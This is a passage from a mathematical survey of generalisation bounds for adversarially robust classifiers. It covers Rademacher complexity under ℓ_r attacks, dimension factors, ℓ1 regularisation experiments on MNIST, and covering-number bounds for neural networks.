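Let $\mathcal G$ be the class of losses $g(x,y)=\phi_\rho(m_\varepsilon(x,y))$, and let $\Phi$ be the largest amount by which the population mean of any $g$ in $\mathcal G$ exceeds its sample mean. Every loss lies between 0 and 1, so replacing one training example changes $\Phi$ by at most $1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality therefore implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta/2$, $\Phi$ exceeds its expected value by at most $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$.

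We then bound the expected value of $\Phi$ by symmetrisation, using a second, independent sample of $n$ examples. The population mean of each $g \in \mathcal G$ is the expected mean of $g$ over this second sample, so the expected value of $\Phi$ is at most the expected largest difference, over $g \in \mathcal G$, between the two sample means. Swapping the $i$-th examples of the two samples flips the sign of the $i$-th term in that difference but leaves the joint distribution of the samples unchanged. We can therefore multiply each term by a random sign without changing the expected value, then bound the two samples' contributions separately. Each sample contributes at most the expected Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal G$, so the expected value of $\Phi$ is at most twice that complexity.

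That complexity is an average over all possible samples, but the learner has only one. Replacing one example also changes $\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal G)$ by at most $1/n$, so McDiarmid's inequality applies again. It adds twice the earlier square root, because the bound contains twice the complexity, and this gives the factor of 3 in the last term. Since $\phi_\rho$ has Lipschitz constant $1/\rho$, the contraction lemma gives $\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal G)\le\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\widetilde{\mathcal F})/\rho$.

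The factor $1/\rho$ enters only in this last step. Awasthi and colleagues print a version that is easy to misread, with $2/\rho$ times the complexity of the loss class. They then bound that complexity by the loss's Lipschitz constant times the complexity of the margins. Applying both steps to the ρ-margin loss gives $2/\rho^2$, which is ten times too large at $\rho=0.1$. The printed version also can't be right for an arbitrary loss, since a large enough ρ would make the complexity term negligible. The correct term is either $2\,\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal G)$ or $(2/\rho)\,\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\widetilde{\mathcal F})$. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves a bound of the same kind and applies the contraction once. Yin and colleagues print a different unnecessary factor. For losses between 0 and $B$, they multiply the complexity of the loss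 class by $B$, although that complexity already grows with the loss. This makes no difference for the ρ-margin loss, where $B=1$.

### Only the ratio W/ρ matters

From here on, $\mathcal F$ contains the scores $w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|_p\le W$, where $\|w\|_p=(\sum_j|w_j|^p)^{1/p}$. For $p=\infty$ the norm is the largest absolute weight. Adding a constant $b$ of size at most $B_0$ to the score would raise the complexity by at most $B_0/\sqrt n$.

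Multiplying $w$ by 10 multiplies the adversarial margin by 10, because the ordinary margin and the amount the attack subtracts from it both grow tenfold. Since $\phi_\rho(t)=\phi_1(t/\rho)$, the loss stays the same if ρ grows tenfold too. The complexity of the margins is proportional to $W$, so the complexity term depends on $W$ and ρ only through the ratio $W/\rho$. A class with $W=1$ and $\rho=0.5$ has the same bound as one with $W=10$ and $\rho=5$, so a learner can set $\rho=1$ and adjust only $W$.

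When $\|w\|_p$ is the dual norm of the attack, a margin of ρ protects against attacks of radius up to at least $\varepsilon+\rho/W$. The complexity term is inversely proportional to the extra distance $\rho/W$. A classifier that only just withstands the attack on its training examples gets a poor guarantee, because a small $\rho/W$ makes the complexity term large and a large $\rho/W$ makes the training loss large.

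### The confidence term under the hinge loss

The last term of the bound is written for losses of at most 1. If losses can reach $c$, the term is $c$ times as large. The ρ-margin loss is capped at 1, so its term does not depend on $\varepsilon$.

On a class of linear scores, the hinge loss can be as large as

$$c=1+\max|w\cdot x|+\varepsilon\max\|w\|_*,$$

which grows with the attack radius. Suppose that 60,000 training inputs have 784 coordinates each, that their Euclidean length is at most 10, and that $\|w\|_2\le1$. At $\delta=0.05$ the confidence term for the ρ-margin loss is 0.017. For the hinge loss without an attack, $c=11$ and the term is 0.18. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.1, the dual norm $\|w\|_1$ can reach $\sqrt{784}=28$, so $c$ rises to 13.8 and the confidence term to 0.23.

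Khim and Loh state a bound on the adversarial hinge risk, but they use the confidence term for losses of at most 1. To bound the hinge risk, that term needs the factor $c$. Without the factor, the right-hand side still bounds the adversarial classification risk, as they also claim. Capping the hinge loss at 1 gives the ρ-margin loss with $\rho=1$, so the robust margin bound applies to the capped loss, and the average capped loss on the training sample is never larger than the average hinge loss. One can therefore train with the convex hinge loss and still use a confidence term that doesn't depend on the attack.

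### How much an attack adds to the complexity

Let the attack have radius $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_r$ norm, and define $r^*$ by $1/r+1/r^*=1$. The dual norm is then $\|w\|_{r^*}$, and the adversarial margin is $y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_{r^*}$. Substituting it into the definition of Rademacher complexity gives

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\widetilde{\mathcal F})=\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{\|w\|_p\le W}\bigl[w\cdot u-\varepsilon v\|w\|_{r^*}\bigr],\qquad u=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i y_i x_i,\quad v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i.$$

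The reduction $\varepsilon\|w\|_{r^*}$ is the same for every example, so the random signs affect it only through their average $v$, which depends on how far one sign outnumbers the other. Since $\mathbb E v^2=1/n$, we have $\mathbb E|v|\le 1/\sqrt n$. With 60,000 signs, one sign typically outnumbers the other by about 200. The ordinary part of the margin, by contrast, differs from one example to the next, so the weights can be chosen to make it match the signs.

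Only half of this imbalance helps the class fit noise. A large $\|w\|_{r^*}$ increases the match if $v$ is negative but lowers it if $v$ is positive, in which case $w=0$ is the best choice for the margin reduction alone. Let $D$ be the largest value of $\|w\|_{r^*}$ among weights with $\|w\|_p\le1$. The margin reduction alone contributes $\tfrac12\varepsilon WD\,\mathbb E|v|$. With four examples, $\mathbb E|v|$ is 0.375 and the contribution is about $0.19\,\varepsilon WD$, compared with $0.25\,\varepsilon WD$ from the general bound $\mathbb E|v|\le1/\sqrt n$.

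The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, which gives the upper bound in the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues:

$$\max\Bigl\{\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F),\ \frac{\varepsilon WD}{2\sqrt{2n}}\Bigr\}\ \le\ \widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\widetilde{\mathcal F})\ \le\ \widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F)+\frac{\varepsilon WD}{2\sqrt n}.$$

The lower bound uses symmetry. Flipping all the random signs turns $u$ and $v$ into $-u$ and $-v$ but does not change their joint distribution, and replacing $w$ by $-w$ does not change its norm. The complexity therefore also equals the expected supremum of $w\cdot u+\varepsilon v\|w\|_{r^*}$ and that of $-w\cdot u+\varepsilon v\|w\|_{r^*}$. Averaging the original expression with $w\cdot u+\varepsilon v\|w\|_{r^*}$ cancels the $\varepsilon$ term and gives the lower bound $\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F)$, so an attack never lowers the complexity.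 Averaging the two new expressions cancels $w\cdot u$ and gives the lower bound $\tfrac12\varepsilon WD\,\mathbb E|v|$. Khintchine's inequality, which bounds the mean absolute value of a sum of random signs from below, gives $\mathbb E|v|\ge1/\sqrt{2n}$.

All this relies on the attack reducing the margin by the same amount at every input. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* treats attacks that reduce the margin by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{w^\top S(x)w}$, where the matrix $S(x)$ changes with the input. The random signs then no longer combine into a single average, so the proof needs a contraction inequality for vector-valued functions.

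### When the dimension enters

It remains to find $D$. If $p\le r^*$, then $\|w\|_{r^*}$ is never larger than $\|w\|_p$. The two are equal when a single weight is non-zero, so $D=1$. If $p>r^*$, Hölder's inequality shows that $\|w\|_{r^*}$ is largest when all the weights have the same size, and then $D$ grows with the dimension. Both cases fit the formula

$$D=\max\bigl(d^{\,1-1/r-1/p},\ 1\bigr).$$

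For $d=784$, the number of pixels in a 28 by 28 image, the values are as follows.

| Attack norm | $\ell_1$-bounded weights | $\ell_2$-bounded weights | $\ell_\infty$-bounded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\ell_2$ | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 1 | 28 | 784 |

Awasthi and colleagues therefore recommend a limit on $\|w\|_p$ with $p$ between 1 and $r^*$. The usual Euclidean limit meets this condition under a Euclidean attack, but only $p=1$ meets it under an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

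For $n=60{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the added term $\varepsilon WD/(2\sqrt n)$ is about $0.0057W$ for $\ell_2$-bounded weights and $0.0002W$ for $\ell_1$-bounded weights. Both are small compared with the attack's effect on the margins. If all 784 weights have the same size and the weight vector has Euclidean length 1, the attack reduces the margin of every training example by $0.1\times28=2.8$, whatever the sample size.

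How much the added term matters also depends on the complexity without an attack. For $\ell_2$-bounded weights and inputs of Euclidean length at most 10, that complexity is at most $10W/\sqrt n$, or $0.041W$, so the attack raises the upper bound by about 14%, to $0.047W$. At this radius, the lower bound shows only that the attack does not reduce the complexity. If every input has length exactly 10, the part of the lower bound that contains $\varepsilon$ cannot exceed the complexity without an attack until $\varepsilon$ is about 0.7, which is most of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

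The dimension matters more when $d$ grows while the length of the inputs stays fixed. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ and length 10, the added term in the upper bound reaches the size of the ordinary term at $d=40{,}000$. If each new coordinate is about as large as the old ones, the length of the inputs grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$, and the two terms grow at the same rate.

The lower bound also applies only to the complexity of the margins. The contraction lemma turns an upper bound on this complexity into an upper bound on the complexity of the losses, but it does not do the same for lower bounds. For example, if every classifier in the class has an adversarial margin above ρ on every training example, all the losses are zero and the loss class has complexity 0, however complex the margins are. The dimension factor is therefore unavoidable in a bound based on the complexity of the margins, but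 this does not prove that a particular trained classifier has a large generalisation gap.

### Sparse and dense weights

In the added terms $0.0057W$ and $0.0002W$, $W$ limits the $\ell_2$ norm in the first and the $\ell_1$ norm in the second, so the ratio of 28 between the coefficients is not always the reduction from using the $\ell_1$ limit. Each class must be large enough to contain the chosen classifier $w$, so we should compare $28\,\|w\|_2$ with $\|w\|_1$. If $k$ of the weights are non-zero and equal in size, then $\|w\|_1=\sqrt k\,\|w\|_2$, and the $\ell_1$ limit reduces the added term by a factor of $\sqrt{784/k}$. This factor falls from 28 when $k=1$ to 1, or no reduction, when $k=784$.

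The complexity without an attack also depends on the norm. For $\ell_1$-bounded weights and coordinates between $-1$ and $1$, it is at most $W\sqrt{2\log(2d)/n}$, which is $0.0157W$ here. This bound still depends on the dimension $d$, but only through the logarithm. The table compares the smallest class of each kind that contains a weight vector of Euclidean length 1, for inputs of length at most 10. The totals are upper bounds on the complexity under attack.

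| Equal non-zero weights | $\|w\|_1$ | Added term, $\ell_2$ limit | Added term, $\ell_1$ limit | Total, $\ell_2$ limit | Total, $\ell_1$ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0057 | 0.0002 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0057 | 0.0004 | 0.047 | 0.032 |
| 49 | 7 | 0.0057 | 0.0014 | 0.047 | 0.111 |
| 784 | 28 | 0.0057 | 0.0057 | 0.047 | 0.444 |

The $\ell_1$ limit gives the lower total only up to eight non-zero weights. With 49 non-zero weights, it still reduces the attack's contribution by a factor of four, but the increase in the ordinary complexity is much larger. The threshold depends on the data and the attack, and rises to 12 weights at $\varepsilon=0.3$. If every coordinate of every input were $+1$ or $-1$, the inputs would have length 28 and the $\ell_1$ limit would be better up to 57 weights.

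Awasthi and colleagues also improve the bound without an attack when the weights are limited in an $\ell_p$ norm with $1<p\le2$. Standard bounds take the norm of each input and then combine the $n$ results. The new bound takes the Euclidean length of each coordinate across the sample and then combines those $d$ lengths, which never gives a larger value. The difference can be large for sparse data. If 10,000 inputs each have a single nonzero entry, equal to 1, all in different coordinates, and $p=4/3$, the norm in the bound falls from 100 to 10, and the constant in front of it also falls slightly.

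### Earlier bounds and more than two classes

Yin and colleagues proved the $\ell_\infty$ case first, with an added term twice as large. They rewrite the supremum as $W$ times the dual norm of a vector whose coordinates have size $\bigl||u_j|-\varepsilon v\bigr|$. The exact coordinates are $\max(0,|u_j|-\varepsilon v)$, because the best weight for a coordinate with $\varepsilon v>|u_j|$ is zero. Their expression is never smaller than the exact value, so the upper bound is valid, but their proof of the lower bound treats the expression as exact. Awasthi and colleagues avoid this step with a symmetry argument and obtain a lower bound of the same form.

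Khim and Loh cover $\ell_r$ attacks in general and assume two limits on the weights at once, $\|w\|_2\le M_2$ and $\|w\|_{r^*}\le M_*$. For inputs of Euclidean length at most $X$ they obtain

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\widetilde{\mathcal F})\ \le\ \frac{M_2X}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\varepsilon M_*}{2\sqrt n}.$$

Khim and Loh's bound contains no power of $d$, and they conclude that attacks have a somewhat limited effect on generalisation. Yin and colleagues conclude from nearly the same inequality that dimension dependence is unavoidable unless the $\ell_1$ norm is bounded. The two conclusions are compatible, because an $\ell_\infty$ attack brings the dimension back through $M_*=\sqrt d\,M_2$ when only the Euclidean limit is known, unless the learner keeps $\|w\|_1$ small. The later theorem gives the dimension factor explicitly for every pair of norms and includes a lower bound, which Khim and Loh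 do not provide.

Both earlier papers also treat $K$ classes, where the classifier computes one score per class and the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest of the others. The constants are much worse than for two classes. For $\ell_2$-bounded weights with $W/\rho=1$ and the same $d$, $n$ and $\varepsilon$ as before, the attack adds 0.011 to the margin bound for two classes. For ten classes, it adds about 0.46 to the bound of Khim and Loh and 0.72 to that of Yin and colleagues, which are large increases because a bound of 1 is useless. Khim and Loh suggest that covering numbers might remove the linear dependence on $K$.

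### Tests of ℓ1 regularisation

In 2018 Yin and colleagues tested their results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes. They trained linear classifiers under $\ell_\infty$ attacks on random samples of only 1,000 images, to make the gap visible. They minimised the worst-case cross-entropy loss plus $\lambda\|w\|_1$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For each pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ they repeated the training ten times with fresh samples. The robust generalisation gap fell as $\lambda$ rose.

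They found the same trend in a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on the whole MNIST training set. For this network, they approximated the worst case with projected gradient descent, which projects the input back into the attack set after each gradient step.

The experiments support the link between the $\ell_1$ norm and the gap, but they don't show that the penalty is useful. A large enough $\lambda$ drives all the weights to zero, which closes the gap but leaves a classifier that does no better than guessing.

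In another experiment, with $\lambda=0$, Yin and colleagues varied the dimension by comparing the original 784-pixel images with versions of 196 and 3,136 pixels. To make the smaller images, they replaced each 2 by 2 patch with one pixel, whose value was the square root of the sum of the four squared values. To make the larger ones, they replaced each pixel of value $a$ with four pixels of value $a/2$. Both changes preserve the Euclidean length of every image, so for $\ell_2$-bounded weights only the added term should change. With two classes, $n=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theoretical values of this term are $0.022W$, $0.044W$ and $0.089W$, in order of increasing dimension. The measured gap also increased with the dimension.

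For linear classifiers, however, enlarging the images has the same effect as doubling the attack radius. The four new weights for each pixel must add up to twice the old weight to give the same scores on clean images. The smallest possible $\ell_1$ norm therefore doubles, and so does the reduction in the margin at any given $\varepsilon$. The comparison between 784 and 3,136 pixels thus confirms that the gap depends on $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, but gives no evidence about any further effect of dimension.

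*On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (2020), a later theoretical paper on $\ell_1$ penalties, analyses the error itself for linear regression with squared loss when the dimension grows much faster than the sample. In this setting, adversarial training against Euclidean attacks tends to fit the training data exactly and generalise poorly. With an $\ell_1$ penalty, both the estimated weights and the adversarial risk converge to the right values if the true weights are sparse enough. The factor $D$ is 1 for both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ limits under a Euclidean attack, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The gain from the $\ell_1$ penalty depends on sparsity rather than on matching the penalty to the attack.

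Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculate the limiting error of adversarial training for linear classifiers instead of bounding it. They assume Gaussian inputs with independent coordinates and labels that follow a linear rule, which may include noise, and let the sample size $n$ and dimension $d$ grow in a fixed ratio. They found that penalising the dual of the attack norm, which is the $\ell_1$ norm for an $\ell_\infty$ attack, can substantially improve both robustness and ordinary accuracy compared with other penalties. When data are scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as the attack radius grows.

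Vilucchio and colleagues do not assume that the true weights are sparse. For dense weights, the complexity bounds alone give no reason to use an $\ell_1$ penalty, but they cover only the gap between the training loss and the loss on new data. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, both losses contain $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so there is reason to keep that norm small even when the gap is negligible. These results are exact for an idealised model, but real images are far from Gaussian with independent coordinates.

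## Bounds for neural networks by covering the attack set

For a linear classifier, the attack lowers the margin by the same amount at every input, and all the bounds so far depend on that. There is no such simple formula for the attack's effect on a neural network's margin. The standard arguments for ordinary networks also fail under attack, because they work one layer at a time. Some researchers therefore replace the adversarial loss with a larger loss that is easier to analyse. Others keep the adversarial loss and approximate it with a finite set of attacks or a finite set of networks.

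### Why the layer-by-layer argument fails

A network with $L$ layers computes

$$f(x)=W_L\,\sigma\bigl(W_{L-1}\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1x)\cdots)\bigr),$$

where each $W_l$ is a matrix of weights and $\sigma$ applies a fixed function to every coordinate, usually $\max(0,t)$, the ReLU. Each coordinate of a hidden layer is a neuron, and the width $m$ is the number of neurons in the widest layer. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length.

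According to *Bridging the Gap*, the best known norm-based bound without an attack is the one Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved in 2017. They cover the first layer's possible outputs on the training inputs with a finite set, then cover the second layer's possible outputs for each member of that set, and continue layer by layer. Each later layer magnifies an error by at most its Lipschitz constant. The layers' covering numbers multiply, so their logarithms add. Dudley's integral, which integrates the square root of the log covering number over all accuracies, then bounds the Rademacher complexity.

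Each layer's cover is small because of a lemma of Maurey. Suppose the absolute values of the weights in an $m\times d$ matrix $W$ add up to at most $a$, and the training inputs, stacked as a matrix $X$, have Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries) at most $b$. Then $W$ is a weighted average of matrices that each have a single non-zero entry, equal to $a$ or $-a$ (plus, if necessary, the zero matrix). If we draw $k$ of these matrices at random, with probabilities equal to their weights in the average, their mean times $X$ is typically within $ab/\sqrt k$ of $WX$. There are $2dm$ single-entry matrices, so about $(2dm)^k$ means are enough. Taking $k$ to be about $a^2b^2/u^2$ gives accuracy $u$, so the log covering number is about $(a^2b^2/u^2)\log(2dm)$, where the dimension $d$ and the width $m$ appear only inside the logarithm.

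The argument needs the first layer to have a fixed input. Consider a hidden layer with the two neurons $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, outer weights $v_1$ and $v_2$, and an example with $x=0$, $y=+1$ and $\varepsilon=1$. If $v=(-1,0)$, the adversary moves the input to $1$, and the hidden values are $(1,0)$. If $v=(0,-1)$, the adversary moves the input to $-1$, and the hidden values are $(0,1)$. The first layer is the same in both cases, but its output at the worst input depends on the outer weights, so we cannot cover that output first. Peeling, another standard argument, uses the contraction lemma to remove layers from the outside in. It also fails, because the adversarial margin is not a function of the hidden values at $x$.

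Part of the difficulty is real and not just a matter of proof technique. For networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most $r$, Yin and colleagues show that the complexity of the adversarial margins under an $\ell_\infty$ attack is at least a constant times

$$r\Bigl(\frac{\|X\|_F}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac dn}\Bigr).$$

Because $w\cdot x=\max(0,w\cdot x)-\max(0,-w\cdot x)$, a network can compute any linear score with $\|w\|_2\le r/2$. Its complexity must therefore contain the factor $\sqrt d$ from the linear case.

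### Replacing the adversarial loss

Yin and colleagues also prove an upper bound, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the input moves, the score $\sum_j v_j\max(0,w_j\cdot x)$ changes at a rate that depends on the direction of movement and on which neurons are active. Suppose the adversary could choose both freely. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the score could then change by at most

$$\varepsilon\max_{s\in\{0,1\}^m,\ t\in\{-1,1\}^d}\ \sum_j v_js_j\,w_j\cdot t.$$

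Finding this maximum is still a hard combinatorial problem. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues replaced it with a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices that is solvable in polynomial time and whose optimal value is at least as large as the maximum. Yin and colleagues subtract an upper bound of this kind from the ordinary margin and apply the ρ-margin loss to the result.

The subtracted quantity depends on the weights and on $\varepsilon$ but not on the input, so, as with linear scores, the random signs affect it only through their average. The attack adds $2\varepsilon b_1b_2/(\rho\sqrt n)$ to an ordinary bound, where $b_1$ limits the sum of the absolute first-layer weights and $b_2$ limits a norm of the outer weights. For fixed $b_1$ and $b_2$, the dimension appears only in a logarithm.

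The tree transformation of Khim and Loh applies to networks of any depth. The worst value of a sum is no worse than the sum of the worst values of its terms, so they let each neuron in the last hidden layer have its own perturbation of the input. They repeat this layer by layer down to the first, until every path from a first-layer neuron to the output has a separate perturbation. Each path starts with a linear function, for which the worst perturbation has the exact formula of the linear case. The resulting function $Tf$ resembles a network unfolded into a tree, and its loss is never below the adversarial loss of $f$.

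Suppose that each first-layer neuron's weights have dual norm at most $M_*$, that the first layer has Frobenius norm at most $F$, and that the inputs have length at most $X_0$. For each later layer, take the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron, and let $A$ be a limit on the product of these sums. Khim and Loh prove that

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(T\mathcal F)\ \le\ \frac{A\,(FX_0+M_*\varepsilon)\,\bigl(\sqrt{2(L-1)\log2}+1\bigr)}{\sqrt n}.$$

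Apart from the norms, this depends on the depth only through $\sqrt L$ and does not depend on the width. However, the transformed loss itself can be far too large. The constant network $\max(0,x)-\max(0,x)$ is again an example, with $x=1$, $y=+1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The real attack does not change the margin. The semidefinite bound reduces it by 0.5, because it allows one neuron to be active without the other. The tree transformation reduces it by 1, because it moves the input to 0.5 for the first neuron and to 1.5 for the second. According to *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Mustafa, Lei and Kloft, 2022), the looseness of the tree transformation grows exponentially with depth.

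A bound on a replacement loss guarantees that the adversarial risk $R_\varepsilon(f)$ is at most the average replacement loss on the training sample plus a complexity term, but it does not limit the robust generalisation gap. Suppose adversarial training has reduced the average ρ-margin loss under attack to 0.05, while the tree-transformed loss of the same network averages 0.9. The bound on the adversarial risk is then above 0.9, so it does not show whether the true risk is close to 0.05. These bounds therefore cannot explain the difference between 96% and 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

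They are more useful to a learner who minimises the replacement loss directly. This minimisation is rarely practical for the tree transformation, since a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons already has a million paths. Khim and Loh suggest restricting the signs of the weights so that many paths share a perturbation. In their example, two perturbations are enough when the hidden layers have non-negative weights.

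Other papers replace the worst case with a specific attack. Gao and Wang (2021) bound the complexity of the loss at the input found by the Fast Gradient Sign Method. This loss is at most the adversarial loss, so a small value does not rule out a stronger attack. *Bridging the Gap* also points out that their bound divides by a lower limit on the size of the gradient, so it is useless where the loss is nearly flat. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025), which studies networks whose layers copy the steps of an iterative algorithm, also uses a complexity measure with no maximum over attacks. It covers the set of possible weights and uses Lipschitz constants to turn this into a cover of the networks.

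Awasthi and colleagues keep the adversarial loss itself, for networks with one hidden layer. *Bridging the Gap* gives their general bound, up to logarithms, as

$$\frac{X_\varepsilon\,\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\,\bigl(1+\sqrt{d(m+1)}\bigr)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $X_\varepsilon$ is the greatest Euclidean length of an attacked input. The factor in brackets is roughly the square root of the number of weights. With 784 inputs and 100 neurons it is 282, which is larger than $\sqrt n$ for a sample of 60,000. With further assumptions on the weights of ReLU networks, they replace this factor by one that depends on the sample instead of the width.

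### Replacing the attack ball by a grid

Mustafa and colleagues turn the adversarial problem into an ordinary one on a much larger sample. They choose a finite set $C_\tau$ of perturbations such that every perturbation in the attack ball lies within distance $\tau$ of one of them. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the ball is a cube of side $2\varepsilon$, which can be covered by cells of side $2\tau$. A grid with $\lceil\varepsilon/\tau\rceil$ points per coordinate is therefore enough, or $\lceil\varepsilon/\tau\rceil^d$ points in all. For other norms, $(3\varepsilon/\tau)^d$ points are enough if $\tau\le\varepsilon$.

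Searching only the grid cannot overestimate the worst loss. It can't underestimate it by much either, because some grid point lies within $\tau$ of the worst perturbation:

$$0\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\bigl(yf(x+\delta)\bigr)-\max_{\delta\in C_\tau}\phi\bigl(yf(x+\delta)\bigr)\ \le\ \mathrm{Lip}(\phi)\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\tau.$$

Now make an enlarged sample that contains every training input shifted by every grid point, each with its original label:

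$$\widetilde S=\{(x_i+\delta,\,y_i):\ i\le n,\ \delta\in C_\tau\}.$$

Suppose the losses of two classifiers differ by at most $u/2$ at every point of $\widetilde S$. Then their largest losses over the grid also differ by at most $u/2$ for every training example. If we choose $\tau$ so that the grid error is $u/2$ as well, a cover of the ordinary losses on $\widetilde S$ at accuracy $u/2$ gives a cover of the adversarial losses on the original sample at accuracy $u$. In symbols,

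$$\mathcal N\bigl(u,\ \text{adversarial losses},\ S\bigr)\ \le\ \mathcal N\bigl(u/2,\ \text{ordinary losses},\ \widetilde S\bigr),\qquad \tau=\frac{u}{2\,\mathrm{Lip}(\phi)\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)}.$$

The right-hand side contains no maximum over attacks, and the input to the first layer is fixed again. Both covers must be accurate at every point, because the average error over $\widetilde S$ could be small even if the error were large at the shift the adversary would choose.

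The enlarged sample is enormous, but this matters less than it seems. For many classes with limited norms, the log covering number on $N$ points is at most about $(K/u)^2\log N$, where $K$ combines the norm limits and the size of the inputs. On the enlarged sample it becomes about

$$\frac{K^2}{u^2}\Bigl(\log n+d\log\frac{\varepsilon}{\tau}\Bigr).$$

The grid thus adds $d\log(\varepsilon/\tau)$ to the logarithm of the sample size. The log covering number includes this term multiplied by $K^2/u^2$, so the same attack increases it more for a more flexible class. After Dudley's integral, the contribution appears under a square root in the final bound.

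For a deep network under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, Mustafa and colleagues bound the robust generalisation gap by the usual confidence term, a term $8/n$ and

$$\frac{C\,L\,X_\varepsilon}{\rho\sqrt n}\ \prod_{l=1}^L s_l\ \Bigl(\sum_{l=1}^L\frac{b_l^2}{s_l^2}\Bigr)^{1/2}\log n\ \sqrt{d\log(\varepsilon\lambda n)+\log(nm)},$$

if we leave out constants and norms inside the last logarithms. Here $C$ is a constant, $s_l$ is a limit on the spectral norm of layer $l$, and $\lambda$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the perturbation. As *Bridging the Gap* restates the bound, $b_l$ is a limit on a group norm, which adds up Euclidean lengths of parts of the layer's weight matrix. The number of classes enters only through a logarithm.

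The attack radius appears here both inside the logarithm and in $X_\varepsilon$. If the clean inputs have length at most $X_0$, then $X_\varepsilon$ can reach $X_0+\varepsilon\sqrt d$ under an $\ell_\infty$ attack and $X_0+\varepsilon$ under a Euclidean one, so the bound also grows linearly in $\varepsilon$. This linear growth disappears if the attacked inputs must stay in a fixed region, as when pixel values between 0 and 1 limit the length to $\sqrt d$ at any attack radius. Theorems that assume such a region, including some on excess risk, can therefore have $\varepsilon$ only inside a logarithm.

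### A numerical case

As an example, the data are 60,000 images of 784 pixels and length at most 10, the attack is $\ell_\infty$ with $\varepsilon=0.1$, and the score has Euclidean Lipschitz constant 1. Its Lipschitz constant in the $\ell_\infty$ norm is at most $\sqrt{784}=28$. With $\rho=0.5$, the ρ-margin loss has Lipschitz constant 2, so the loss changes by at most 56 per unit of perturbation. To keep the grid error to 0.01, we need $\tau=0.01/56\approx0.00018$, or 560 grid points per coordinate.

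The grid has $560^{784}$ points, but it is used only in the proof and never has to be constructed. The logarithm of the number of points is $784\times6.33\approx4{,}960$, and adding $\log n=11$ gives about 4,970. The square root of 4,970 is roughly 21 times the square root of 11, so the attack multiplies the complexity term by about 21, not counting any change in the size of the inputs.

| Change | Log of enlarged sample size | Effect on its square root |
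|---|---|---|
| None | 4,970 | |
| ε doubled to 0.2 | 5,520 | +5% |
| Lipschitz constant ten times larger | 6,780 | +17% |
| Attack with 4 parameters, a million grid points each | 66 | −88% |

Doubling the radius has little effect through the logarithm. It has a larger effect through the maximum length of the attacked inputs, which rises by 22%, from 12.8 to 15.6. Using a crude estimate of the Lipschitz constant also changes the bound little, which matters because the estimates available for networks are crude.

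The last row covers attacks such as rotating and shearing an image. Mustafa and colleagues also analyse these attacks. The adversary chooses the four entries of a 2 by 2 matrix, so the grid needs only four dimensions, regardless of the number of pixels. They conclude that the complexity of the set of attacks matters more than the dimension of the input, and suggest projecting inputs onto fewer dimensions to reduce that complexity.

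For the $\ell_\infty$ attack, the bound is far from useful. Even if $C$, $L$ and the two norm factors were all 1 and we ignored the factor $\log n$, the main term would be $12.8\times70.5/(0.5\times245)\approx7.4$, while the loss cannot exceed 1. For a linear classifier with $W=1$, the direct calculation gives a complexity term of only 0.19 in the same setting. The grid argument allows for a different attack on each classifier at each input, whereas the worst attack on a linear classifier takes the same form at every input. Mustafa and colleagues note that their bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt d$ for linear models.

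They also prove that if the training loss under attack is zero and the margin loss is smoothed to remove its corners, the bound decreases like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. When the loss is near zero, it varies little, so its sample average estimates the expected loss more precisely. But the faster term is roughly the square of the slower one, so it helps only once the slower one is below 1.

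### Covering the weights instead

If two networks have nearly the same loss at every input the adversary can reach, no attack can separate them by much. More precisely, for any two losses $h_1$ and $h_2$,

$$\Bigl|\max_{x'}h_1(x')-\max_{x'}h_2(x')\Bigr|\ \le\ \max_{x'}\bigl|h_1(x')-h_2(x')\bigr|.$$

A cover of the networks that is accurate over the whole region of possible inputs therefore needs no grid. The simplest way to get one is to cover the weight matrices, because networks with nearly equal weights have nearly equal outputs at all inputs of limited length. Xiao and colleagues did this in 2022 and obtained a bound on the complexity of order

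$$\frac{X_\varepsilon\,m\sqrt{L\log L}\ \prod_l s_l}{\sqrt n}.$$

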